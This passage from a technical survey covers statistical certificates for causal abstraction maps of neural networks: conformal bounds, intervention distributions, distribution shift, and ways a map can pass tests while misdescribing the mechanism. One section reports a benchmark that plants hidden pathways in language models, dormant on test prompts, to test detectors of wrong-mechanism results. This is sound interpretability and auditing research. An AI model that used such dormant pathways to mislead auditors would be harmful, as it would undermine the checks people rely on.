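Ashok and May compared each probe prediction with the model's own later output, without changing any activations or using a high-level model. Their results show that the activations contain information about that output, but not that the model uses this information to produce it. To test an abstraction map, a researcher would calibrate the probe on runs with interchange interventions and take the correct values from the high-level model.

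Such data are easy to collect, because a network can process the same input with and without an intervention. In medicine, a patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, any set guaranteed to cover an individual's treatment effect must have infinite expected length.

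### Perception errors in a verified control system

Formal verification can also use conformal bounds as inputs. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and another controls the car. Verifying the image network directly is too hard, so they replaced it with the true position plus an error within a conformal bound. The verification tool Verisig then computed every state the car could reach with errors up to that bound.

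The bound has to hold for a whole run of 90 time steps, with α = 0.05. Waite and colleagues divided the possible positions into M regions and gave each region α/M, instead of taking the simple approach of calibrating each time step separately at α/90. For each calibration run, a region's score is the largest error that occurs while the car is in that region, so the region's bound covers all the time steps the car spends there. By the union bound, the probability that any region's bound fails is at most α.

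The table shows how much of α each scheme allocates to one bound and how many calibration runs it requires for that bound to be finite.

| Scheme | Share of α = 0.05 per bound | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| One bound per time step (90) | 0.056% | 1,799 |
| One bound per region (7) | 0.71% | 139 |
| One bound for the whole run | 5% | 19 |

Waite and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 others to calibrate the bounds, which was too few for finite bounds at each separate time step. A single bound for the whole run needs the least data, but it allows for the largest errors everywhere. Regions help because the perception errors depended strongly on the car's position.

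They compared their method with an existing one that varies the error bound over time but calibrates it on whole runs. With seven regions, the widest range of positions the car could reach at any time step was 0.115, compared with 0.225 for the existing method. Part of this advantage came from weak tuning of the existing method. In an extended study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tuned it on 200 runs instead of 100, and its widest range fell to 0.177. Verification with seven regions took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the existing method, because Verisig has to follow separate branches when the possible positions span more than one region.

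Geng and colleagues also allowed α to be split unequally among the regions, which made little difference for Mountain Car. They then tested a small racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. With nine regions, the reachable area was 2.456 square meters, almost the same as the 2.469 for the best time-based bound. The verified distance to the nearest wall was 21 centimeters instead of 20. The bounds held on 97.5% of test runs, above the 95% target, probably because adding up the risks of all the regions is conservative.

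For Mountain Car, the time-based bound with the best tuning held on 94.2% of 2,000 test runs. This is consistent with its 95% guarantee, which is an average over calibration sets. With 1,800 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs, the measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

Both studies only observe the perception network, comparing its estimates with the true state in simulated runs. Their guarantees require new runs to use the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as the calibration runs. The approach would also work for an abstraction map with a numerical variable, such as a position that a decoder reads from the activations. An engineer could bound the decoder's error and verify the high-level model for every error within that bound. If the argument also depends on the effects of changing the variable, the calibration runs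 have to include interventions.

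## Which distributions of inputs and interventions must the certificate assume?

All the bounds so far use a random sample of tests to draw a conclusion about further tests of the same kind. A certificate that R ≤ ε therefore depends on four assumptions:

- The test inputs are a random sample from D.
- The interventions are a random sample from Π, independent of the inputs.
- The tests are independent of one another, or at least exchangeable in the case of conformal sets.
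- Anyone who later relies on the certificate uses the same network, on inputs from D, and asks about interventions from Π.

A careful tester can make the sampling assumptions true by design, but testing under D and Π cannot confirm the assumption about later use, because that assumption is a forecast.

The tester can at least observe the inputs a deployed network receives and choose an input distribution D that resembles them. If the test sentences come from a template instead, the certificate covers only sentences drawn at random from that template. The network may handle other sentences differently, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher found for GPT-2 small.

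Networks in normal use don't usually undergo interventions such as swapped activations, so we can't determine the right intervention distribution Π from records of past use. Choosing Π means deciding which interventions' effects the high-level model should be able to predict.

### How much the result depends on Π

In Asiaee's digit experiments, Π depends on the swap probability p and on the rule for drawing the source image, so drawing it from a different collection also changes Π.

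For a compressed network with 256 units, increasing p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the average number of swapped units from about 26 to 128. The estimated fidelity falls from 0.984 to 0.559 for the network with merged units and from 0.954 to 0.521 for the randomly pruned network, although the maps are unchanged. One tester can therefore correctly certify F ≥ 0.90 for both maps at p = 0.1, while another can correctly show that F is below 0.70 for both at p = 0.5.

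The choice of p can also affect which map looks better. With 128 units and p = 0.1, merging units gives a fidelity of 0.956, compared with 0.917 for variance-based pruning. At p = 0.5, the estimates are 0.483 and 0.493, which are too close to rank.

Asiaee also compared three measures of disagreement at four swap probabilities (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5): a 0–1 score, the KL divergence between the two output distributions, and the ordinary distance between the outputs, with the last two clipped to between 0 and 1. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, estimated fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the confidence intervals for the three scores overlapped. At 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 by the 0–1 score and 0.578 by clipped KL, and their intervals were about 0.03 apart. Fidelity may be lower by the KL score because that score also counts changes that leave the top-ranked digit the same.

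Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, from weak to strong. A joint certificate for such a family is practical. To certify R ≤ 0.01 at all four swap probabilities, the tester can run 299 tests at each and issue the certificate only if all 1,196 are clean. If R exceeds 1% at any of the four, the 299 tests at that probability will all be clean less than 5% of the time, so the joint certificate needs no union bound.

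### Deriving the interventions from the hypothesis

Experimenters are free to choose the swap probability in these experiments. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, removes this choice by deriving the interventions from the hypothesis being tested. A hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what each part represents implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps those activations and checks whether the network performs as well as before.

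In one example, the input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B represents whether the second does, D represents whether at least one of those two does, and C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so the experimenter may replace A's value on one input with its value on the other. The experimenter may do the same for D but not for B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C can take its value from any input.

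The algorithm works backward from the output. For each activation that is important under the hypothesis, it picks an input uniformly at random from all those in the dataset that give the matching high-level variable the same value. It then applies the same rule to the earlier activations that feed into this one, so a single run can mix many inputs.

An ordinary interchange test would also swap B between the two inputs and check that the output changes as the high-level model predicts. Causal scrubbing never changes the value of a high-level variable. It tests whether differences that should be irrelevant under the high-level model are in fact irrelevant.

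Because Π now depends on the hypothesis, certificates for two hypotheses at the same ε aren't equally strong. For example, the hypothesis that every activation encodes the complete input allows no swaps between different inputs, so it passes with no disagreements. Causal scrubbing also compares average performance with and without the swaps, so opposite changes can cancel. If the swaps turn 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the disagreement rate is 10%.

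Redwood Research replaces activations only with values taken from real inputs. It objects that two common alternatives, setting an activation to zero or to its average over the dataset, push the network into unnatural states.

### Activations the network never produces by itself

Real replacement values don't fully solve this problem, because their combination can still be unnatural, as it was in some swaps on the first AND network.

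Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the set of natural activations contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A convex set has this property only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc.

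They also measured the effect in language models for three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

The certificate's bound on R, the disagreement rate under Π, still holds. But agreement in states that the network never enters may be poor evidence about how it works in the states it does enter.

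Some departures from the natural states are harmless. If W is the weight matrix of the next layer and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, the next layer computes exactly what it would have computed without the change. Other departures produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which four activations feed three units:

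u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and B otherwise. The intervention adds the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and should change the answer from B to A.

| State (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
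| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions succeed, so the measured disagreement is zero. But the first succeeds entirely because of u₃, which is zero in every natural state.

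A departure can also appear harmless on the tested inputs but be harmful on others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a context value v. After the first intervention in the table, the network answers A if v is below 0.75 and C if v is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, it never answers C in that range. If D contains only contexts with v below 0.75, the tester finds no disagreement.

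As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained the map with a penalty that pulls each altered activation vector toward the average of natural vectors with the same high-level values. On a synthetic task, training with the penalty alone gave a distance between altered and natural activations of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training, and IIA was above 99% either way. Maps with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes left out of training. But a small distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

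### Detecting right answers from the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a benchmark for that problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest level that any benchmark prompt reaches, so it stays inactive on those prompts and the model behaves as before, but an intervention can push it over the threshold. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the planted pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

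Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. An obvious detector measures how far the altered activations are from natural ones at the intervention site. Two such distances from earlier work never scored above 0.62, and they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. On that task, successes through a planted pathway looked more natural than genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision.

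Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the network while holding each unit in later layers within the range it has on natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual units out of their natural range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also checks combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases but was no better than guessing on the pronoun task for Qwen2.5-7B.

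When maps were trained with distributed alignment search on the benchmark's pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes came mainly through planted pathways that drive units out of range. In GPT-2 small, for example, one kind of pathway led to a map with 91% success on held-out tests, and 90% of those successes came mainly from the planted units. A certificate for this map could be statistically perfect and still mislead readers about the model's own mechanism. Adding a training penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes in GPT-2 small that came mainly from planted units from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

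Planted pathways don't show how often natural ones occur. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was deliberately prevented from using the direction that normally carries the variable. In one setting on verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes looked suspicious. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the same check detected 80% to 94% of the planted out-of-range cases but at most 2.6% of the cases in which only the combination was unnatural.

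A tester can build such a detector into the certificate by counting a test as failed if the outputs differ or if the detector flags the run. All the earlier bounds apply to this stricter score. The certificate then limits the share of tests in which the outputs match through a wrong mechanism that the detector catches, but not the share in which the detector misses it.

### What survives a change of distribution

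Suppose a tester draws inputs and interventions from a joint distribution P and certifies that the disagreement rate R_P is at most 0.01, but later use follows another distribution, Q. The network and the high-level model are deterministic, so they either always or never disagree on a given pair of input and intervention. Let S be the set of pairs on which they disagree. Then R_P = P(S) and R_Q = Q(S), so the two rates can differ only if P and Q assign different probabilities to S.

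The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. S is one such set, so

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q).

If instead Q makes no pair more than B times as likely as P does, adding up the probabilities over S gives

R_Q ≤ B·R_P.

With B = 10, a certified rate of 0.01 becomes 0.1. The table gives the better bound for each of several changes, assuming that P and Q are otherwise the same.

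| Change from P to Q | TV(P, Q) | B | Bound on R_Q if R_P ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code rises from 10% to 50% of prompts | 0.40 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Computer code rises from 10% to 100% of prompts | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| The tests excluded 10% of inputs, and later use includes them | 0.10 | infinite | 0.11 |
| Swap probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, with 256 units | 0.21 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.22 |
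| Swap probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with 256 units | almost 1 | 10¹⁷⁹ | none |
| Every image has a faint new watermark | 1 | infinite | none |

The row about excluded inputs describes what some researchers do. Liu and Chen, for instance, kept only prompts that the model answers correctly by a clear margin. If such a filter removes 10% of the inputs and the failure rate on the rest is 1%, the overall failure rate could still be almost 11%.

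The bounds are pessimistic because they cover the case where all failures lie exactly where Q adds weight. They permit a large jump between swap probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11, yet Asiaee's estimates moved by only a few points between 0.05 and 0.2. If Π changes, the tester can run new tests, because the tester controls the interventions. A change in D is harder to handle, since the new inputs may not exist yet. If they do, sampling from them requires far fewer tests than using the bound. Certifying R_Q ≤ 0.01 through a ratio of B = 10 requires R_P ≤ 0.001, which takes 2,995 tests without a failure, whereas drawing tests from Q takes 299 without a failure.

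### Reweighting the calibration data

When the ratio between the two distributions is known for every input, the tester can do better than a worst-case factor. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced such a correction for conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration test i gets a weight wᵢ, the probability of its input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The new input x gets a weight w(x) in the same way. As *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out, the score of test i then counts with probability

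pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w(x)),

and the remaining probability, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold q is the smallest score at which the accumulated probability reaches 1−α.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration tests use English text and 100 use computer code. Suppose also that the decoder is so much worse on code that every code score is higher than every English score. With α = 0.1, the usual threshold is the 901st lowest score, which is the lowest code score. The sets cover nearly all English inputs and about 1% of code inputs, or 90% overall. If code later rises to half of all inputs, coverage drops to about 50%.

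Reweighting gives each English test a weight of 0.56 and each code test a weight of 5. This raises the threshold to the 81st of the 100 code scores. The sets now cover about 80% of code inputs and all English inputs, which restores the average to 90%.

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct value doesn't. This assumption can easily be false in medicine or economics, but it holds automatically for an abstraction map if "input" means the pair of input and intervention, because two fixed, deterministic models produce the activations and the correct value.

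Knowing the ratio is the harder requirement, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls it the key assumption. A tester can estimate the ratio from samples of both distributions, but the coverage then depends on the quality of the estimate. Reweighting also uses the data less efficiently, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of tests at (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is 360 instead of 1,000 in the example.

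If a new input x is very unlike the calibration data, its weight w(x) makes up a large share of the sum. At α = 0.1, once w(x) exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible value.

### Protecting against small shifts of every input

Reweighting can't help with the faint watermark, because no calibration image has one. Total variation treats the watermarked images as completely new, although each is almost identical to an old one. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this similarity. It measures how far, on average, one has to move the probability mass of P to turn it into Q, so a faint watermark on every image gives only a small distance.

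Felekis and colleagues use this distance in the robust training mentioned earlier. The distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed noise form a Wasserstein ball, and the detailed and the high-level causal model each have their own ball. Training alternates between shifting the noise samples within the balls to make the error as large as possible and adjusting the map to reduce that error. For a map with matrix T, they prove that the worst squared error is at most the average over interventions of

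(r_H + ‖Z‖ + r_L·‖T‖)²,

where Z is the mismatch on the observed data, and r_L and r_H are the sizes of the allowed shifts in the detailed and high-level models. A map with a large ‖T‖ amplifies shifts in the detailed model, so the bound favors maps with a small one.

The concentration result described earlier determines how large the balls must be. It requires independent samples from light-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are very rare.

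In the experiments, robust training usually helped when the test data were very noisy. In simulations with linear causal models, ordinary training was slightly better on clean data and fell behind as the share of noisy data grew. For colored digits with noise added to every test image, ordinary training gave an error of 22,201, about 100 times the error at the theorem's radius. After the images were rotated by 30 degrees, the relative error was 1,781% for ordinary training, 102% at the theorem's radius and 28% at the best radius. (A map that always outputs zero has a relative error of 100%.)

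The theorem's radius was too large for colored digits but much too small in a linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, where it was 0.11 and the best radius was 4. When Felekis and colleagues mismatched some of the interventions in that simulation, the theorem's radius led to an error of 459, compared with 306 for ordinary training and 304 for the best radius. The best radius is the one that performed best among several they tried in each setting, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic.

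Trained networks generally don't meet the assumptions of this theory. It requires each variable in the detailed model to equal a function of its causes plus its own independent noise. A network has no such noise, because the input determines every activation. The theory also assumes that the causal graphs and the matching of interventions are known, and that the abstraction map is linear. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, but some researchers use more flexible, nonlinear ones.

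A small Wasserstein distance between two test distributions doesn't limit how much a 0–1 disagreement rate can differ between them. If a score changes by at most L when a test moves by one unit of distance, its average changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. A 0–1 score can jump from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small move, so it has no finite L. In the worst case, adding a faint watermark to every test image could turn every passing test into a failure.

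### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary searches for an input on which the map fails. If even one exists and the adversary finds it, Q puts all its weight on that input and R_Q = 1, however small R_P was. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and B may be extremely large, since it is one divided by the input's probability under P. The tester can't correct for this by reweighting, because the ratio between Q and P depends on where the map fails, which the tester doesn't know.

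These bounds apply to an adversary only if the adversary's choice of tests is limited. If an adversary can draw N random tests from P and submit any one of them, the submitted test can fail only if at least one of the N draws is in the failing set, which has probability at most N·R_P. With R_P ≤ 0.01 and ten draws, the failure rate is at most 10%. With 100 draws, the bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing, and if R_P is exactly 0.01, the adversary succeeds 63% of the time.

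An adversary who can inspect the network can use gradient descent to search for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. A developer may also find failures unintentionally, because using the high-level model to choose among many candidate inputs may favor those on which that model is wrong. Ruling out failures on such inputs requires a proof that covers every input the search could reach, like the verifier's proofs for small regions around chosen examples.

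## Can a map pass the test and still misdescribe the network?

If the network and the high-level model agree on every input in D under every intervention in Π, the disagreement rate R is zero. Even then, the network may not use the high-level model's variables to compute its answers, because some other mechanism could produce the same agreement.

Statisticians distinguish between estimation and identification. Estimation means getting close to a true value from a sample, and more data helps. Identification concerns whether knowing that value exactly would settle the question we care about. A certificate deals only with estimation. If several mechanisms are compatible with R = 0, more tests from the same D and Π can't show which one the network uses.

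### A map that credits the wrong input

The problem can arise even in a network with just two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network copies x₁ into a hidden unit h₁ and x₂ into a hidden unit h₂, then outputs h₁, so x₂ has no effect on the output. The high-level model copies its only input, Y₁, into a variable Y₂ and outputs Y₂. The proposed map correctly pairs Y₂ with h₁ but wrongly pairs Y₁ with x₂.

Now let D contain only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). We can run each input unchanged, with h₁ set to 0, or with h₁ set to 1, which gives six tests. For example, on (0,0) with h₁ set to 1, both models output 1. The two models agree on all six tests, both on the values of the variables and on the outputs. The map therefore passes the exact test of causal abstraction on D, even though it attributes an effect of x₁ to x₂. On the input (1,0), the high-level model predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

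Even if an explicit condition, "x₁ = x₂", limits the explanation to D, it still names the wrong cause, and anyone who tries to control the output by changing x₂ will fail. The condition only ensures that the explanation's predictions are correct.

Swapping x₂ alone from (1,1) into (0,0) would expose the mistake, because it produces (0,1), where the network outputs 0 and the high-level model outputs 1. But (0,1) lies outside D, so a tester who excludes unnatural combinations cannot run the tests that could separate two perfectly correlated inputs.

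A larger D doesn't remove the problem entirely, because for any finite set of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on another input. Conclusions about untested inputs therefore always need some assumption about which mechanisms are plausible.

### Any network, any algorithm

A sufficiently flexible map can produce false agreement even when D is varied. Let φ be an invertible function that recodes a layer's activations into new coordinates. As in distributed alignment search, which restricts φ to rotations, the experimenter swaps coordinates in the new code and then applies φ⁻¹ to turn the mixed code back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without such a restriction, some φ aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

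- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

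In the proof, countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. We can therefore choose φ so that each coordinate alone uniquely identifies the entire activation vector. With two coordinates, for example, the first input might get the code (1, 1) and the fourth (4, 4).

Replacing the first input's first coordinate with the fourth input's gives the code (4, 1). This code identifies the source and the base, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the matching swap. No ordinary input produces (4, 1), so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it, and we pick an activation vector on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. There are always enough such vectors to give each mixed code its own, which keeps φ invertible.

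The map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network's later layers only output them. The fifth condition is necessary because swapping an input with itself changes nothing for any φ, so the network's own answer has to be right.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a map, so the paper also tested this with reversible neural networks as φ. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network held the two equalities. With reversible networks, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so that difference disappeared. Even on an untrained, randomly initialized network, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%. The exception was an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the paper attributes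 to the limited capacity of the reversible networks.

The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models, on the name-completion task from Asiaee's GPT-2 experiment. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size.

These scores come from held-out tests, so ordinary statistical overfitting doesn't explain them. Such a map could earn a valid certificate on fresh tests even though the network can't do the task. However, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training data, so the map would not have earned a certificate for a D with new names.

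### Restricted maps and random networks

An obvious response is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA from the start. This suggests that the linear maps were tracking something the model had learned. The researchers share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly.

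It is an open question whether large language models encode causal variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained model doing so, although small recurrent networks do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and days of the week on a circle, but some researchers count these as linear features with several dimensions.

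A second reply is to train the same kind of map on a control, an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, a high IIA on the trained network is weak evidence that the map is faithful. If it fails, the map at least depends on something the network learned, though not necessarily on the proposed variable.

Sutter and colleagues show how a linear map can misdescribe a trained network. Suppose one coordinate of a layer, g, encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and later layers don't use it to choose the verb. Another coordinate, v, determines the verb, which is "are" if v is positive and "is" otherwise. All subjects are singular, so v is −0.5 in every sentence. If we replace a "man" sentence's component along the direction halfway between the g and v axes with that of a "woman" sentence, its (g, v) values change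 from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The swap makes it look as if the network derives the verb's number from the subject's gender.

Sutter and colleagues describe a parasite feature, a variable that joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. A linear map can also amplify the shift along the steering direction. The amplification must be strong enough that a difference in the feature changes the output, but weak enough that ordinary variation among inputs with the same feature does not. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever some amplification meets both conditions, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

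The mismatch in the gender example is easy to detect because a network that outputs "the woman is" already differs from a high-level model that predicts "are", before anyone swaps anything. The mismatch in the second example is harder to detect because the network solves the task. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and the high-level model has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could.

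Several findings suggest that this carry variable is a parasite:

- In the two coordinates, one direction separated sums with and without a carry, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each class of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output.
- Deleting both coordinates reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% for deleting two random dimensions.
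- The same carry signal could also be linked to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten.

The deletion result isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component.

### The dispute over subspace patching

An earlier dispute concerned a similar mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that turns a number x into the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The signal seems to pass through h₃, because h₂ is always zero on ordinary inputs and the output ignores h₁.

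With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Both swaps output the source number for every pair of numbers, so both directions have R = 0. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction an illusion because it uses variation in h₁, which does not affect the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

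Makelov et al. (2023) propose removing the part of a direction that does not affect the next layer and checking whether the swap still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the genuine direction, h₃, fails this check too. Most of h₃ lies in directions that do not affect the output, and swapping only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5.

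That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the supposed illusion. In a network with a single output number, the rescaled check can't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They argue that real networks have separate components, which make some descriptions more natural than others.

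For the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, they trained one direction in the eighth layer's MLP, a block of units that earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs. Each direction was supposed to encode the order of the two names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

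| Location | Learned direction | Without the ignored part | Entire component | IIA of learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% | 74.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and swapping the entire MLP has the opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect didn't depend on what the MLP had learned. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, and they take this as evidence that distributed alignment search can also find faithful variables.

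Wu and colleagues take an IIA of 4.2% to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important. For certificates, Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a map with R near 96% would never get one. A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is more worrying. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model recall a different fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished without the ignored part, and swapping the entire MLP did almost nothing.

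Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about the network's geometry, and think a well-supported example would reveal hidden causal structure. They describe a high-level model with an IIA of 100% as faithful "under the set of interventions we perform". A certificate with a small ε supports only an approximate version of that claim.

### Unstated assumptions and misleading scores

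Lin and Liu (2026) note in *Position* that a high IIA can come from a spurious alignment that the optimizer learned. They argue that interpretability papers should follow econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that identify it. They want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if an assumption fails.

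In an audit of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, and eight treated a validation score, fully or partly, as a substitute for such assumptions. In a larger audit of 30 papers, again none had such a section, and between 19 and 26 made the substitution, depending on how disagreements between two coders were resolved.

The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only abstracts and basic publication details, so they were unlikely to find a dedicated section, and they often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu present the counts as support for a norm, not as an estimate of how common the problem is, and the argument for the norm doesn't depend on them. Researchers who see interpretability as engineering can avoid the requirement by making no causal claims.

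The choice of score can cause a further problem, as a study of circuits found. Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by replacing all signals outside it and measuring how close the output distribution stays to the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with how well each circuit reproduced the model's behavior on separate prompts. Among equally large circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's behavior less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

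They also studied ten small networks whose mechanisms are known. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, in at most 9.3% of comparisons an altered circuit scored higher than the true one despite behaving worse, and the average loss in agreement was below 0.4 percentage points. When the replacements were zeros, the rate reached 77% in one network, and the average loss reached 61 points in another. The low figures are mildly reassuring for interchange interventions, which also insert values the network computed on other inputs, but the study didn't test abstraction maps.

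Replacing the original signals seems to cause part of the problem by changing the conditions in which the circuit operates. When Geng and colleagues restored some of those signals, 96 of 100 selected errors reversed. A certificate can't correct such errors, because it would only measure the misleading score more precisely.

### When the mechanism matters

Some uses of a map need only accurate predictions. For example, the bound on how often the network violates a requirement holds even if the map includes a variable the network doesn't normally use. Steering by the tested method also works in that case, so someone who wants Llama to answer 81 instead of 91 can do it by changing the carry variable.

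Other uses require a map with the right mechanism. A developer who deletes the carry variable to stop the model from adding correctly will find that accuracy barely changes. An auditor checking whether gender influences a model's decisions could report an influence that exists only during swaps. Anyone who relies on the high-level model outside D risks the error seen in the two-input network, where the map was perfect only when x₁ and x₂ were equal.

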